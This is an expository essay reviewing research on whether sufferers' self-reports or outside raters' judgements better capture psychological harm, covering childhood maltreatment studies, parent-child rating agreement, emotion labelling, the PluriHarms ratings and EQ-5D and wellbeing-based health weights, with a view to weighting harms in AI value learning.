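
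Agreement also depended on how researchers asked. Kappa was 0.22 for interviews and 0.11 for questionnaires. *Agreement between retrospective and prospective assessments of childhood abuse revisited* (Nivison, Filetti and colleagues, 2024) used the Adult Attachment Interview, in which adults talk about their early relationships, at ages 19 and 26. Kappa reached 0.56 against abuse that a Minnesota study had documented from birth to age 17. That is one sample, but it suggests that developers would collect more accurate memories of mistreatment with an interview than with a tick-box form.

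### Recollections, records and later illness

If court records and people's own recollections identify different people as maltreated, researchers should be able to test which is more closely associated with later illness. Danese and Widom (2020), in *Objective and subjective experiences of child maltreatment and their relationships with psychopathology*, had an unusually good sample for this. Between 1967 and 1971, courts in one metropolitan area of the US Midwest had substantiated the abuse or neglect of 908 children. Researchers matched them with 667 children of the same age, sex, ethnicity and social class who had no such record. About twenty years later, interviewers traced 1,196 members of the two groups, asked what had happened to them as children and assessed them for psychiatric disorders including depression, post-traumatic stress and drug abuse.

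King's College London's *Personal accounts of childhood maltreatment matter more for mental health than official* (2020) compares risk with that of people who had neither a court record nor a recollection of maltreatment. People with both a record and a recollection had a 35% greater risk of some disorder, and people who recalled maltreatment but had no record had a 29% greater risk. People with a record who reported no maltreatment appeared to have no greater risk, even though a court had established that the maltreatment happened. Ellwood's *Psychopathology resulting from childhood abuse is more strongly linked to subjective rather* (2021) reports that the pattern held across gender, race, type of disorder and type of maltreatment.

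These "subjective" measures recorded whether people said certain things had happened, not how much those things had hurt, so the result doesn't show that a first-person severity rating predicts illness. About half of the interviewed people without an official record recalled maltreatment, so a label built only from official records would have missed a large group of people with raised risk.

The follow-up, *Associations Between Objective and Subjective Experiences of Childhood Maltreatment and the Course* (Danese and Widom, 2023), used two further interviews, at average ages of about 40 and 41. At each, participants filled in questionnaires on depression and anxiety over the past week. Danese and Widom counted how often each person scored above the clinical threshold and compared the groups. In the table, the rate among people with neither a record nor a recollection of maltreatment is set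 to 1, and the brackets hold 95% confidence intervals. The last column also adjusts for any depression or anxiety that people had experienced by the first interview.

| Group | People | Depression | Anxiety | Depression, adjusted for earlier illness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 262 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Record only | 173 | 1.37 (0.89–2.11) | 1.40 (0.84–2.31) | 1.33 (0.91–1.97) |
| Recollection only | 252 | 1.49 (1.02–2.18) | 1.58 (0.99–2.52) | 1.34 (0.90–2.00) |
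| Both | 492 | 2.28 (1.65–3.15) | 2.30 (1.54–3.42) | 1.93 (1.39–2.69) |

Danese and Widom conclude that the link between maltreatment and later illness was "largely attributable to the subjective experience". The table supports a weaker claim. The rate of depression was 1.49 with only a recollection and 1.37 with only a record. Only the first figure is statistically significant, but the two intervals overlap almost entirely, and the record-only group was the smallest. After the adjustment, the figures are 1.34 and 1.33. People with both a record and a recollection clearly did worst, but the follow-up can't show that recorded maltreatment is harmless when the person doesn't recall it.

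Taken separately, records and recollections were also about equally associated with depressive episodes. People with a record, whatever they recalled, had 1.67 times as many episodes as people without one, and people with a recollection had 1.75 times as many as people without one.

### Does illness colour the memory?

The main objection to reading these results as support for self-report is that the illness may produce the recollection. Someone who is depressed at 29 may remember childhood as darker than it was, and may well be depressed again at 40. Her recollection would then predict her later depression without having contributed to it. The adjusted column partly supports this objection, because the figure for people with only a recollection fell and was no longer statistically significant. Adjusting for illness in the year before the first interview gave a similar result, at 1.38. For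 people with both a record and a recollection, the rate stayed clearly raised after either adjustment.

Danese and Widom reply that the adjustment may remove too much. If thinking of oneself as a maltreated child had already made someone ill by 29, that illness is part of the damage, and subtracting it hides a real effect. This is a fair reply, but the study can't tell which came first, because it asked about childhood and about illness for the first time in the same interview. There is some direct evidence that illness affects what people report about their childhood. Francis, Tsaligopoulou and colleagues (2023), in *Subjective and objective experiences of childhood adversity*, cite longitudinal work in which a rise in depression predicted a rise in reported maltreatment, though a small one.

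A related worry is that the same person supplied both measures. Someone who tends to answer yes, or to see most things negatively, will report more maltreatment and more symptoms, so the two will correlate even if neither caused the other. In the follow-up, ten years separated the recollection from the symptom questionnaires, so a passing mood can't explain the correlation, though a lasting temperament could.

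Francis and colleagues examined this more directly in a meta-analysis of 17 studies of maltreatment, bullying and bad neighbourhoods. Self-reports of maltreatment correlated with mental illness at 0.16 after controlling for objective measures, while objective measures correlated at only 0.06 after controlling for self-reports. After pooling maltreatment and bullying, they found that the stronger predictor depended on who rated the symptoms. When participants rated their own symptoms, the figures were 0.15 for self-reported adversity and 0.02 for objective measures. When a parent or teacher rated them, the figures were 0.07 for self-reports and 0.11 for objective measures.

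Only four of the studies used outside ratings of illness, and the difference was not statistically significant for maltreatment alone. Shared answering habits still seem likely to explain part of the advantage of self-reports, but perhaps not all of it, since parents and teachers may miss symptoms that the child feels.

Outcomes that don't depend on anyone's opinion would help in judging self-reports. PsyPost's *Childhood maltreatment linked to greater cognitive difficulties than previously thought* describes a study that found low to moderate cognitive deficits, concentrated among people with objective records of maltreatment. People who recalled maltreatment but had no record of it showed no such deficits. However, people who recalled it had more episodes of depression and anxiety, whether or not they had a record. A developer who had relied only on participants' reports would have found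 the depression but missed many of the people with cognitive deficits.

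## What outside raters can and cannot see

A colleague who rates the excluded worker's loneliness can judge it only from her behaviour. Her loneliness first has to change something about her, such as her face, her appetite or the tone of her emails. The colleague then has to see the change or read about it in the case description, and recognise it as loneliness rather than tiredness or a bad temper. If any of these steps fails, his rating will be too low however bad she feels.

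These losses add up quickly, as some invented numbers show. Suppose the worker has 100 bad days. She shows some sign of distress on 60 of them, the colleague is around for half of those, and he reads the sign correctly 70% of the time, so he notices 21 bad days. For a sprained wrist, the three figures might be 95%, 90% and 95%, and he would notice about 81. Visibility is the share of a change in felt distress that shows up in observer ratings. If he rates all the other days as 0, visibility is about 0.2 for the exclusion and 0.8 for the sprain.

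A second colleague who works different shifts will see the worker on some of the days that the first one missed, but a hundred crowd workers who all read the same three sentences about the worker won't add any information about those days.

### Where emotional harm drops out

People sometimes hide distress from those who know them best. Jørgensen, Vestergaard and colleagues (2024), in *Attachment Problems and Mentalizing Capacity Relate to Parent–Child Informant Discrepancies*, studied 91 Danish girls aged 14 to 17 with borderline personality disorder, a condition marked by unstable moods and relationships. The girls averaged 32.5 on a scale of anxiety, withdrawal and physical complaints, while their parents' ratings of them averaged 25.3. Girls who reported more of these symptoms than their parents did also tended to describe worse relationships with their parents and better ones with friends.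 The researchers suggest that some children hold back negative feelings because they expect their parents to dismiss them. Part of the link between this gap and worse relationships with parents may come from the relationship questionnaire, which asks the girls whether their parents can tell when they are upset. If the explanation is right, though, a friend would sometimes be a better rater than a parent.

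Other harm shows up too late. Psychiatrists recognise a delayed form of post-traumatic stress disorder, in which a person doesn't meet the full criteria until at least six months after the event. A rater who reads a report written the week after a robbery can't see that the victim will later develop the disorder.

A rater may also see the cue but not the circumstances that give it meaning. Li and colleagues compared the emotion labels that outside readers gave to posts with the labels the writers gave. They give the example of someone writing that they got a cup of coffee, which could express almost any feeling, depending on who wrote it and when. The excluded worker might write it about her eightieth coffee break alone. Many of the posts that raters misread most badly were Reddit comments, which the raters saw without the rest of the conversation.

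Some triggers look harmless, such as flies in a water bottle. Exclusion can too, since much of it consists of invitations that nobody sends. Even a visible injury may be a poor guide to distress. *Psychological Symptoms in Children with Radioulnar Synostosis* (Albayrak, Kayis and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 children who could not rotate a forearm because its bones had fused. Two surgeons measured how well each child could move the elbow and shoulder, and the children answered questions about anxiety and depression. After adjusting for age, the study found no statistically supported association between the children's movement and their symptoms.

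With so few children, the study could easily have missed a moderate one. None of the children could rotate the forearm at all, so the study could not compare them on their main disability. But many clinicians have little besides the arm to judge from. Albayrak and colleagues cite a survey of 107 clinicians who treat hand and arm differences, in which only 38% routinely screened for mental health concerns.

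### What parents and teachers notice

Most of the evidence on how well observers rate psychological problems comes from children's mental health, where clinicians often collect ratings of a child's condition from several informants, who can include the child. Psychologists divide the problems into internalising ones, such as anxiety and low mood, and externalising ones, such as aggression and rule-breaking. If observers struggle mainly because they can't see feelings, informants should agree much more about externalising problems than about internalising ones.

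Informants agree only slightly better about behaviour than about feelings. *The validity of the multi-informant approach* (De Los Reyes, Augenstein and colleagues, 2015) combined 341 studies published between 1989 and 2014. The average correlation between informants was 0.25 for internalising problems, such as anxiety, and 0.30 for externalising problems, such as aggression. One informant's ratings therefore account for about 6% of the variation in another's for internalising problems and 9% for externalising ones. The difference is in the expected direction, but it is small enough to cast doubt on the view that outsiders judge feelings badly and behaviour well.

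Informants disagree partly because they watch the child in different places. *Whose School Is Safe?* cites an older review that found an average correlation of 0.60 between informants of the same type, such as two parents, and 0.28 between informants of different types. A boy who hits his classmates may be gentle at home, in which case his teacher and his mother will disagree about behaviour that anyone in the room could see.

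However, adults who share a setting with a child can still miss the child's anxiety. Pedersen, Jozefiak and colleagues (2021), in *Psychometric properties of the Brief Problem Monitor (BPM)*, studied Norwegian schoolchildren who had all reported clearly more anxiety or depression than average. Parents and teachers each rated these children's symptoms at an average of about 2.6 on a scale from 0 to 12. That may still be higher than an ordinary child's score, but it is low on the scale for children who said they were struggling. Parents and teachers agreed moderately about which children had attention or behaviour problems, but only weakly about which were anxious or sad.

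Keller, Langmeyer and colleagues (2026), in *Patterns of agreement between children and parents in SDQ subscales*, compared how 5,224 German children aged 11 to 17 and a parent (or, rarely, another carer) of each child answered the same questions about the child. Their answers correlated at 0.46 for emotional problems and 0.45 for conduct problems, which suggests that parents see feelings about as well as they see behaviour.

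A correlation between parents' and children's ratings can be high even if the parents consistently give lower scores. Children rated their emotional problems at 2.66 out of 10 on average, while their parents rated them at 1.70, about a third lower. For conduct problems, the averages were 1.60 and 1.52. A model trained on the parents' ratings would therefore learn that emotional problems are milder than the children report, but its ratings of conduct problems would be close to the children's own.

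The other reason is random error, which pulls a correlation down. Statisticians can estimate what the correlation would be without it:

corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of one rating × reliability of the other)

Keller and colleagues estimated reliability from how consistently people answered the five questions on each scale. The reliabilities of the children's and parents' answers were 0.71 and 0.68 for emotional problems, but only 0.45 and 0.59 for conduct. The corrected correlation is 0.464/√(0.71 × 0.68), or 0.67, for emotional problems, and 0.450/√(0.45 × 0.59), or 0.87, for conduct. The second figure is probably too high, because this method tends to underestimate the reliability of short scales that cover different behaviors, such as losing one's temper and stealing. Still, parents seem to see conduct problems more clearly than emotional ones, even though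 the raw correlations are nearly equal. Differences in reliability may also have narrowed the gap in the meta-analysis, but checking this would require the reliability of the measures in all 341 studies.

Outside raters can agree closely with first-person reports. In the study of children with fused forearms, children's and parents' reports of anxiety and depression correlated at 0.80, and the average scores were nearly identical. But the study included only 24 families, many of whom had presumably spent years talking about the child's arm.

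### Agreement on single questions

The individual questions in the German study show at which step the process fails. People answered each one with 0 (not true), 1 (somewhat true) or 2 (certainly true).

| Question | Child's average | Parent's average | Weighted kappa | Adjusted kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Often worries | 0.80 | 0.32 | 0.16 | 0.19 |
| Often unhappy | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.29 | 0.67 |
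| Physical complaints | 0.41 | 0.46 | 0.42 | 0.52 |
| Bullied | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.41 | 0.78 |
| Fights | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.78 |

Worrying is the clearest case of a feeling that parents don't see. Parents do much better on headaches and stomach aches, which children complain about, and on bullying. The bullying result is encouraging for anyone who wants outside labels for that kind of harm. But parents do badly on fights, which are easy to see but usually happen when parents aren't there.

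The last two columns give very different impressions of the same answers, so it helps to know how kappa works. Cohen's kappa is the agreement between two raters beyond what chance would produce, as a share of the most there could be:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose that 5 of 100 children say they get into fights, and 5 of the 100 parents say their child does, but only one child is on both lists. The two sources agree about 92 children, 91 of whom nobody mentioned. Since fights are so rare, chance alone would produce agreement in 90.5% of cases, and kappa is (0.92 − 0.905)/(1 − 0.905), or about 0.16. The adjusted version removes the effect of rarity by treating both answers as equally common, so that chance agreement is one half, and gives 0.84. (The weighted version in the table also gives partial credit for near misses, such as a 1 against a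 2.)

Both numbers are correct, but a developer who wants to find harm needs raters who identify the same people as suffering. In this example, parents and children together identified nine children and agreed on only one. Keller and colleagues likewise warn that a high adjusted kappa may only reflect both sides answering no.

They also grouped pairs with similar patterns of answers. On emotional problems, about 16% of pairs fell into a group where the child reported distress and the parent saw little of it, and about 15% fell into a group where the parent reported problems and the child mostly did not. The number of groups was partly a judgement call, since the statistical criteria did not clearly favour one number. But parents evidently don't underrate every child by the same amount, so a developer can't correct their labels by adding a constant.

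### Which qualities other people judge better

In *Who Knows What About a Person?* (2010), the psychologist Simine Vazire argued that outsiders are at a disadvantage when a trait is hard to observe, and that people judge themselves poorly when a trait is highly desirable or undesirable, because they badly want one answer to be true. Anxiety is hard to see and not especially shameful, so people should judge their own better than others can. Nearly everyone wants to be intelligent, so friends should judge a person's intelligence better than that person does.

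To test this, Vazire had 165 people rate themselves and collected ratings of each from four friends and up to four strangers. She then compared the ratings with the participants' behavior in laboratory tests. People were the best judges of their own anxiety-related traits, and friends were the best judges of traits related to intellect. All three groups did about equally well on traits like talkativeness, which are easy to see and fairly harmless to admit.

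By this rule, the excluded worker is the best judge of how lonely she is, and her colleagues may be better judges of whether she is difficult to work with. The rule's implications for humiliation are less clear, because humiliation is hard to see but also painful to admit to oneself. Vazire's account is also about lasting traits, while a harm label describes an episode, so applying the account to harm labels requires an extra assumption. *Whose School Is Safe?* proposes that each informant should be most accurate about outcomes in the setting they observe, a related idea that doesn't depend on traits.

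### Strangers reading text

A crowd worker who labels text for an AI developer knows far less about its author than a parent knows about a child. Li and colleagues gave each of their 729 posts to three raters who shared the author's age group, gender and race, and to three who differed in at least two of these. Across emotions, the similar raters' median kappa against the author's own labels was 0.28, slightly above the dissimilar raters' 0.24. The combined vote of five language models reached 0.32.

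On average across emotions, the models picked up 50% of the instances that authors had marked, while the similar human raters picked up 29% and the dissimilar ones 24%. The models' labels were right 38% of the time, the same as the similar raters' labels. So the models did better mostly because they named more emotions without losing accuracy. For sadness and grief, which matter more for harm than amusement does, the similar raters did as well as the models or better. The models dated from 2024, so newer ones may well have a larger lead.

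Raters did best when the author had more or less named the feeling, with words like "happy" or "thank you". They did badly with a post introducing a ringneck dove called Toki, though its author had marked the post as expressing love, excitement and optimism. Many errors remained when Li and colleagues merged the 28 categories into seven, so raters weren't only confusing neighbouring emotions such as joy and excitement.

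The authors' labels also had problems. Members of the research team judged that 9.2% of them could not reasonably be justified by the post, but kept them in the analysis because nobody else can check what an author felt. Authors also marked what the post *expressed*, so if someone was miserable but kept it out of the post, misery did not count as a correct answer. The study therefore doesn't measure how often raters miss feelings that people leave out of their posts, and raters would presumably do worse at judging felt distress.

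*A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz* (Labat, Demeester and Hoste, 2025) is a customer service study that tried to get closer to what people felt. In it, 179 people played customers in written chats with what they believed was a chatbot. The replies actually came from a human operator, who had been told to leave them pleased, indifferent or annoyed. Each participant then labelled the emotions in their own first conversation, and three outside raters labelled the same messages.

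Labat and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 minus the ratio of actual disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It is interpreted like kappa but can handle several raters and partly matching answers. The outside raters' agreement was 0.61 with one another but only 0.21 with the participants.

The outside raters agreed almost perfectly about gratitude, with an alpha of 0.96, presumably because customers wrote "thank you", which people say to chatbots out of habit. But in more than half of the messages that anyone labelled as grateful, only the outside rater saw gratitude. In over 70% of the messages that anyone labelled as fearful, only the participant had reported fear. An airline passenger who is afraid of missing a funeral may just ask when the next flight leaves.

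The participants were acting, so it is hard to know whether they reported their own feelings or those of the customer they were playing. They also labelled their messages afterwards. Some of the disagreement is surely due to that.

### Whether raters have to feel it

A rater with a full and accurate description of what happened still has to work out how it felt. Adam Smith thought observers could do this only by imagining themselves in the sufferer's place. *Changing Places*, a theoretical work on how people judge one another's emotions, adds a second step, in which observers adjust for how the sufferer differs from them. If a rater's imagined reaction is too mild, the estimate starts too low.

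Nordgren, Banas and MacDonald (2011), in *Empathy Gaps for Social Pain*, tested whether people judge social pain, such as the pain of rejection, differently when they are feeling it themselves. Some participants played a computer game of catch in which the other players stopped throwing them the ball. They then gave higher estimates of social pain than participants who had not been left out. Kellogg Insight's *Downplaying Social Pain*, an account from Nordgren's business school, adds that being left out made people more sensitive to exclusion but not to other unpleasant experiences. In a further experiment, teachers who were feeling social pain judged emotional bullying to be more painful, and recommended more help for its victims and harsher punishment for the bullies.

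Nordgren and colleagues conclude that people underestimate social pain unless they are feeling it. Their experiments show only that people who are feeling social pain rate it as more severe than people who are not. Somebody who has just been snubbed may overestimate how much other people suffer, and without a measure of what the sufferers felt, we can't tell which group was closer. The finding is still a problem for outside labels, because it means that they depend on whether the rater is feeling social pain at the time.

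Hiring raters who have been excluded themselves may not close the gap, because participants showed the same gap when they judged social pain from their own past. Someone whose team ignored her two years ago may now rate exclusion much like anyone else.

There seems to be no published direct replication, and the related evidence is mixed. In *Social Exclusion Down-Regulates Pain Empathy at the Late Stage of Empathic Responses*, excluded and included people gave similar ratings of how unpleasant pain was, although their brain responses differed. This is compatible with an effect limited to social pain. An earlier experiment by Bass and colleagues (2014) is harder to reconcile with such an effect, because exclusion in the same kind of game did not change people's empathy for someone going through a breakup.

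*Acetaminophen study yields new insights into neurobiological underpinnings of empathy* describes a placebo-controlled experiment that better supports the general mechanism. Students who had taken 1,000 mg of acetaminophen rated blasts of loud noise as less unpleasant, both for themselves and for other people, than students who had taken a placebo did. So raters do seem to judge other people's feelings by their own. It is much less certain whether people in an ordinary mood underrate social pain in particular, and by how much.

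### When the sufferer may be the one in error

A sceptic could accept every correlation so far and argue that the self-reports are inaccurate. Perhaps parents are right that their children don't worry much, and the children exaggerate.

Low agreement can't show whether children's reports or other people's ratings are more accurate. If the errors in two ratings are independent, the correlation between the ratings is the product of each one's correlation with the truth. De Los Reyes and colleagues found an overall average correlation of 0.28. We would see this if children's reports were perfect and other people's ratings correlated with the truth at 0.28, if the reverse were true, or if both correlated with the truth at about 0.53.

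The two sides may also disagree without either being wrong. *Whose School Is Safe?* explains that a disagreement may reflect error or behaviour that really does change from one setting to another. Averaging the ratings makes sense if the cause is error, but it loses information if the behaviour itself differs. *Conceptual, methodological, and measurement factors that disqualify use of measurement invariance techniques* likewise objects to statistical checks that treat a gap between a parent's and a teacher's ratings as a fault in the measurement.

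A better test is which source predicts something that neither supplied, and observers sometimes do better. In the childhood maltreatment research, court records identified adults with cognitive deficits whom the participants' own recollections missed. In Vazire's study, friends predicted participants' performance on tests of intellect better than the participants did. Observers can also add to self-reports. In *Evaluating the validity of brief prototype‐based informant ratings of triarchic psychopathy traits*, other people's ratings of prisoners' personalities improved the prediction of hopelessness and substance problems beyond the prisoners' self-ratings, though they did not help with self-harm. This is fairly strong evidence that the observers had noticed something real, because the prisoners had reported those problems themselves.

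Jørgensen and colleagues think either the parent or the child can be more accurate, depending on the family. When parents in their study reported more aggression and rule-breaking than their daughters did, the daughters tended to score lower on a test of how well they understood their own and other people's minds. Those girls may not have noticed how their behaviour affected others. But a parent who habitually dismisses a child's feelings is likely to underrate them, and in that case the child's report is more accurate.

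The disagreement can be useful. *The discrepancies in parent and teacher reports of children's behavioral inhibition* cites research in which certain patterns of disagreement between informants predicted suicidal thoughts in depressed adolescents. A developer who keeps only the average of the two ratings loses that warning sign.

But the ratings have to predict the right outcome. Keller and colleagues cite a study in which adolescents' and parents' ratings together predicted diagnoses and the use of mental health services better than either did alone, which is a good reason to collect both. But parents often decide whether a child sees a therapist, so their ratings would help predict appointments even if the parents had misjudged how the child felt.

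## How heavily each source weighs psychological against physical harm

A value learner applies the weights it learned from old cases to new ones. If raters misjudge one worker's loneliness, the error mostly disappears among thousands of other labels, but if they consistently rate loneliness too low compared with injuries, the warehouse planner will make the same bad trade-off every week. Observers miss distress more easily than injuries, so one would expect their labels to give psychological harm too little weight and sufferers' own labels to give it more. There is decent evidence that observers' labels do underweight it, but whether sufferers' labels give it more weight depends on which question they answer.

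### Ratings of requests to an AI

In *PluriHarms*, 100 Americans rated how harmful it would be for an AI to give a helpful answer to each of 150 requests. A question about the weather in Seattle marked the bottom of the scale, and a question about how to traffic children across borders marked the top. Language models tagged each request with the harmful actions it might lead to, the effects of those actions and the values at stake. The researchers fitted a weighted sum of these features, much like the planner's severity formula, to the ratings. They used the lasso, a method that drops features that add little to the prediction, and 42 remained.

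Child harm, self-harm and criminal activity raised the ratings, while psychological harm and social harm had negative coefficients. The researchers conclude that people tend to weigh immediate, tangible risks more heavily than psychological ones.

It would be easy to read the negative coefficient as a sign that people think a request is less harmful if it might cause distress. But a coefficient in a regression with many features compares requests that are alike in all the other features. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the fitted formula is

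rating = 30 + 40 × (criminal activity) − 5 × (psychological harm)

and that 40 of the 50 requests tagged with psychological harm also involve a crime, compared with 10 of the 50 other requests. The requests tagged with psychological harm average 30 + 32 − 5, or 57, and the others average 30 + 8, or 38. The raters in this example clearly see the first group as more harmful, and the coefficient is still negative.

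Something like this could easily happen with self-harm, which is a separate feature in *PluriHarms*. A request about ways to hurt oneself probably gets both tags, and the self-harm coefficient may absorb most of the raters' concern about the person's state of mind. *PluriHarms* limits the overlap between features, but its maximum variance inflation factor of 5 still allows the other features to predict up to 80% of the variation in any one of them.

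The coefficient also depends on the choice of requests. Most were written to be at least somewhat harmful, so a request without psychological harm usually involves some other harm. A negative coefficient can therefore mean that psychological harm adds less than other harms do, not that it makes a request less harmful. A developer who copied the coefficient into the planner would get the absurd result that humiliating an injured worker lowers the predicted severity of her injury.

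The raters also judged requests rather than harm that had already happened. To rate a request for help with a cruel message, someone has to guess whether the user will send it and how the recipient will take it. The rating therefore mixes severity with probability, and the planner would count probability twice if it multiplied the rating by the chance of harm. All the features together explained only 27% of the variation in ratings. *PluriHarms* is some evidence that outside raters give psychological harm little extra weight, but the planner can't use it to calculate how bad loneliness is relative to a sprained wrist.

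Raters with more experience of toxic behaviour online tended to give higher ratings, which hints at a difference between people who have been harmed and people who have not. But the higher ratings were for harm in general, and rater traits explained only about 2% of the variation.

### How many years the public would give up

Health economists have been deriving harm weights from human judgements for decades, and governments use the results to ration treatment. In England, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) advises the health service on which treatments are worth their cost. It measures benefits in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), where a year in full health counts as 1 and a year in poor health counts as less. To work out how much less, NICE uses a value set, a formula that converts a description of someone's health into a number. NICE's *Better data for better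 decisions* explains that a value set is based on ordinary people's judgements of how bad various conditions would be. A value set is therefore a severity model trained on observer ratings, or at least on ratings by people who are mostly imagining the conditions.

The descriptions come from the EQ-5D, a questionnaire that covers mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. In the original version, each of these five areas has three levels (no problems, some problems and extreme problems), which gives 3⁵ or 243 possible health states.

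The first UK value set takes more off the value of a year for pain than for anxiety or depression. Extreme pain takes off 0.386 and extreme anxiety or depression 0.236, while the middle levels take off 0.123 and 0.071, according to slides published by the Paul-Martini-Stiftung, a German medical foundation. *Using Happiness to Value Health* (Dolan, 2011) describes how researchers built the set. They asked 3,395 members of the public time trade-off questions, with ten years as the time in poor health, and used a separate procedure for states that a respondent considered worse than death. They then ran a regression on the 2,997 complete sets of answers to estimate how much each level of each dimension takes off the value of a year.

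On these figures alone, the public weighs extreme pain about 1.6 times as heavily as extreme anxiety or depression. That overstates the gap, because the formula also takes off 0.081 for having any health problem and 0.269 for having any problem at the extreme level. For someone whose only problem is extreme pain, the value of a year is

1 − 0.081 − 0.269 − 0.386 = 0.264

and for someone whose only problem is extreme anxiety or depression it is 0.414. The public would in effect give up 7.4 of ten years to escape the pain and 5.9 to escape the anxiety or depression, which is a ratio of about 1.3. Developers who read weights off a fitted model can make the same mistake whenever two harms share a term.

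These weights also come from old interviews, conducted in 1993 according to Biz, Alava and Wailoo (2026), *Switching From EQ-5D-3L to EQ-5D-5L in England*. Rowen, Mukuria and Nathan (2026), in *A UK value set for the EQ-5D-5L*, have since replaced them using new time trade-off interviews and a five-level questionnaire instead of the three-level one. According to the Office of Health Economics' commentary, *Seven reflections on the UK EQ-5D-5L value set*, anxiety or depression now carries relatively more weight and mobility relatively less, although pain is still the public's biggest concern. Attitudes to mental illness may have changed in thirty years, but according to the commentary, the new questionnaire and interview method may explain part of the shift.

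Lamb reports in *NICE has updated how it values quality of life* that NICE has confirmed it is adopting the new value set. The change will affect decisions. When Biz and colleagues recalculated 11 past appraisals of treatments that improve people's lives without extending them, the estimated benefit fell by 37.5% on average, even though only the weights and the questionnaire behind them had changed.

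### Comparing two people's health

The Global Burden of Disease study, which used to rely on expert judges, now gets its disability weights from pairwise comparisons made by the public. Interviewers describe two imaginary people in a few everyday words each and ask which is healthier. A statistical model closely related to Bradley–Terry turns the answers into scores.

Such scores have no natural zero or unit, so the researchers also had to place them on a scale from full health to death. They asked some respondents to compare health programmes, such as one that prevents 1,000 rapid deaths and one that prevents a lasting illness in a larger number of people. The answers suggest how many cases of an illness people consider as bad as one death.

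In the study's 2013 revision, the public weighted severe depression more heavily (0.658) than the terminal phase of an illness such as cancer with pain medication (0.540). The description of severe depression probably helped, because it mentions overwhelming, constant sadness and a wish to harm or kill oneself, so respondents didn't have to infer the distress. A time trade-off interview with the EQ-5D gives them only a phrase such as "extremely anxious or depressed". Outside raters seem able to weigh psychological harm heavily when the case description includes the feelings that a bystander would miss.

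Neither the Global Burden of Disease study nor the EQ-5D has a weight for social exclusion itself. The Global Burden of Disease comparisons are about health, and being ignored by colleagues is not an illness. The EQ-5D would register a worker's months of exclusion only if she became anxious or depressed, or could no longer do her usual activities.

### Weights from people's own wellbeing

Dolan argues that imagination is a poor guide to how bad a condition is. People who walk with a cane mostly think about other things, but someone imagining life with a cane focuses on the cane and assumes that cane users think about it all day. Dolan calls many physical disabilities "part-time" experiences and suggests that mental health problems are more "full-time" because they keep drawing a person's attention. If so, the public will overestimate how bad many physical problems are relative to mental ones.

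In his alternative, people report their health on a questionnaire and, separately, how satisfied they are with life or how they felt yesterday. A regression then estimates how much lower wellbeing is among people with each health problem. Those estimates become the weights, so the method uses first-person reports without asking anybody to compare conditions.

Dolan tried this with an online and telephone survey of 1,173 Americans, adjusting for income, age, employment and other circumstances. The table shows the results beside the old UK decrements. The public's decrements are on a scale from death to full health, while the wellbeing scales run from the lowest possible answer to the highest. The numbers can therefore be compared only within a row.

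| Source of the weights | Moderate pain | Moderate anxiety or depression | Extreme pain | Extreme anxiety or depression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public's time trade-offs | 0.123 | 0.071 | 0.386 | 0.236 |
| Life satisfaction | 0.021 | 0.134 | 0.047 | 0.280 |
| Yesterday's mood | 0.047 | 0.182 | 0.117 | 0.388 |

In the public's trade-offs, moderate anxiety or depression counts for a little over half as much as moderate pain, but it counts for more than six times as much in the life satisfaction data and nearly four times as much in the mood data.

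The figures for extreme problems are uncertain because only about 25 people reported extreme anxiety or depression and about 30 reported extreme pain. The estimated effect of extreme pain on life satisfaction is not statistically different from zero, and its margin of error extends to about 0.19. The same analysis estimated higher life satisfaction for the few people confined to bed than for people with no mobility problems, which Dolan attributes to the small sample. The figures for moderate problems are more reliable because they are based on hundreds of people.

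A larger British dataset gives a similar result. Dolan used 27,865 interviews from a household survey that asked about health in 1999 and 2004. When he compared each person's answers across the two years, the worst level of mental health was associated with life satisfaction 0.145 lower on a scale from 0 to 1, about three times the figure of 0.048 for the worst level of pain. When he also included differences between people, the figure for mental health was 0.214. Much of the gap between the two mental health figures probably arises because some people are gloomy by temperament and report both poor mental health and low satisfaction in any year.

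The British questionnaire also asked about energy, which the EQ-5D leaves out, so a model trained only on EQ-5D answers can't learn a weight for it. The lowest energy level was associated with life satisfaction 0.097 lower, twice the difference for the worst pain.

*Sick but satisfied* (Dolan, Kavetsos and Tsuchiya, 2013) cites similar results from a Latin American survey and from patients, so the pattern doesn't depend on one dataset. *Valuing health* (Dolan and Metcalfe, 2012), a short journal report, also compares wellbeing with preferences.

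### Doubts about the wellbeing weights

The mood measure overlaps with the health questionnaire. Dolan calculated mood from ten feelings, including "depressed", "worried", "sad" and "stressed", so someone who ticks "anxious or depressed" on the questionnaire has nearly answered the mood question already, whereas someone who ticks "pain" has not. This overlap inflates the weight of anxiety and depression, regardless of how bad they are. Life satisfaction is less affected, though a person having a bleak month may still rate everything lower.

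Another difficulty is that anxiety and depression come with other troubles. If the excluded worker reports depression and low life satisfaction, the regression will attribute the whole loss to depression, because it has no data on how her colleagues treat her. *Subjective wellbeing versus utility*, a health economics working paper, reports that the EQ-5D was among the questionnaires least able to explain people's wellbeing, while the AQoL-8D, which has more questions about psychological and social life, explained it fully. The paper argues that preferences and wellbeing may be closer than they seem and that part of the apparent conflict comes from poor measurement. This is a serious objection to using Dolan's figures as a weight for depression. It matters less to a developer who wants to know whether psychological and social harm affects people's lives, since some of the extra weight presumably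 belongs to things like loneliness.

Smith, Brown and Ubel (2008), in *Are subjective well-being measures any better than decision utility measures?*, accept many criticisms of trade-offs but argue that wellbeing measures also have substantial problems. One practical problem is that wellbeing scales have no point for death, so they can be used to rank harms to people who survive but not to work out how much loneliness would be as bad as a shorter life.

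The public also doesn't always underrate mental health in this comparison. Dolan compared the British wellbeing weights with the public's answers to standard gambles and found that the relative impact of mental health was about the same in both, but the public gave more weight to pain and to physical and social functioning. A planner that favours physical safety too strongly may have learned the right weight for depression but too large a weight for pain.

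### Giving the public better information

If outsiders weigh psychological harm too lightly because they don't know what it does to people, they should underestimate its effects. *Are preferences over health states informed?* (Karimi, Brazier and Paisley, 2017) asked 62 members of the public to predict how six combinations of health problems would affect things such as enjoyment of life and personal relationships, then compared the resulting rankings with what people who had such problems reported in a large international survey. Participants underestimated how much anxiety or depression reduces enjoyment and harms relationships relative to physical problems.

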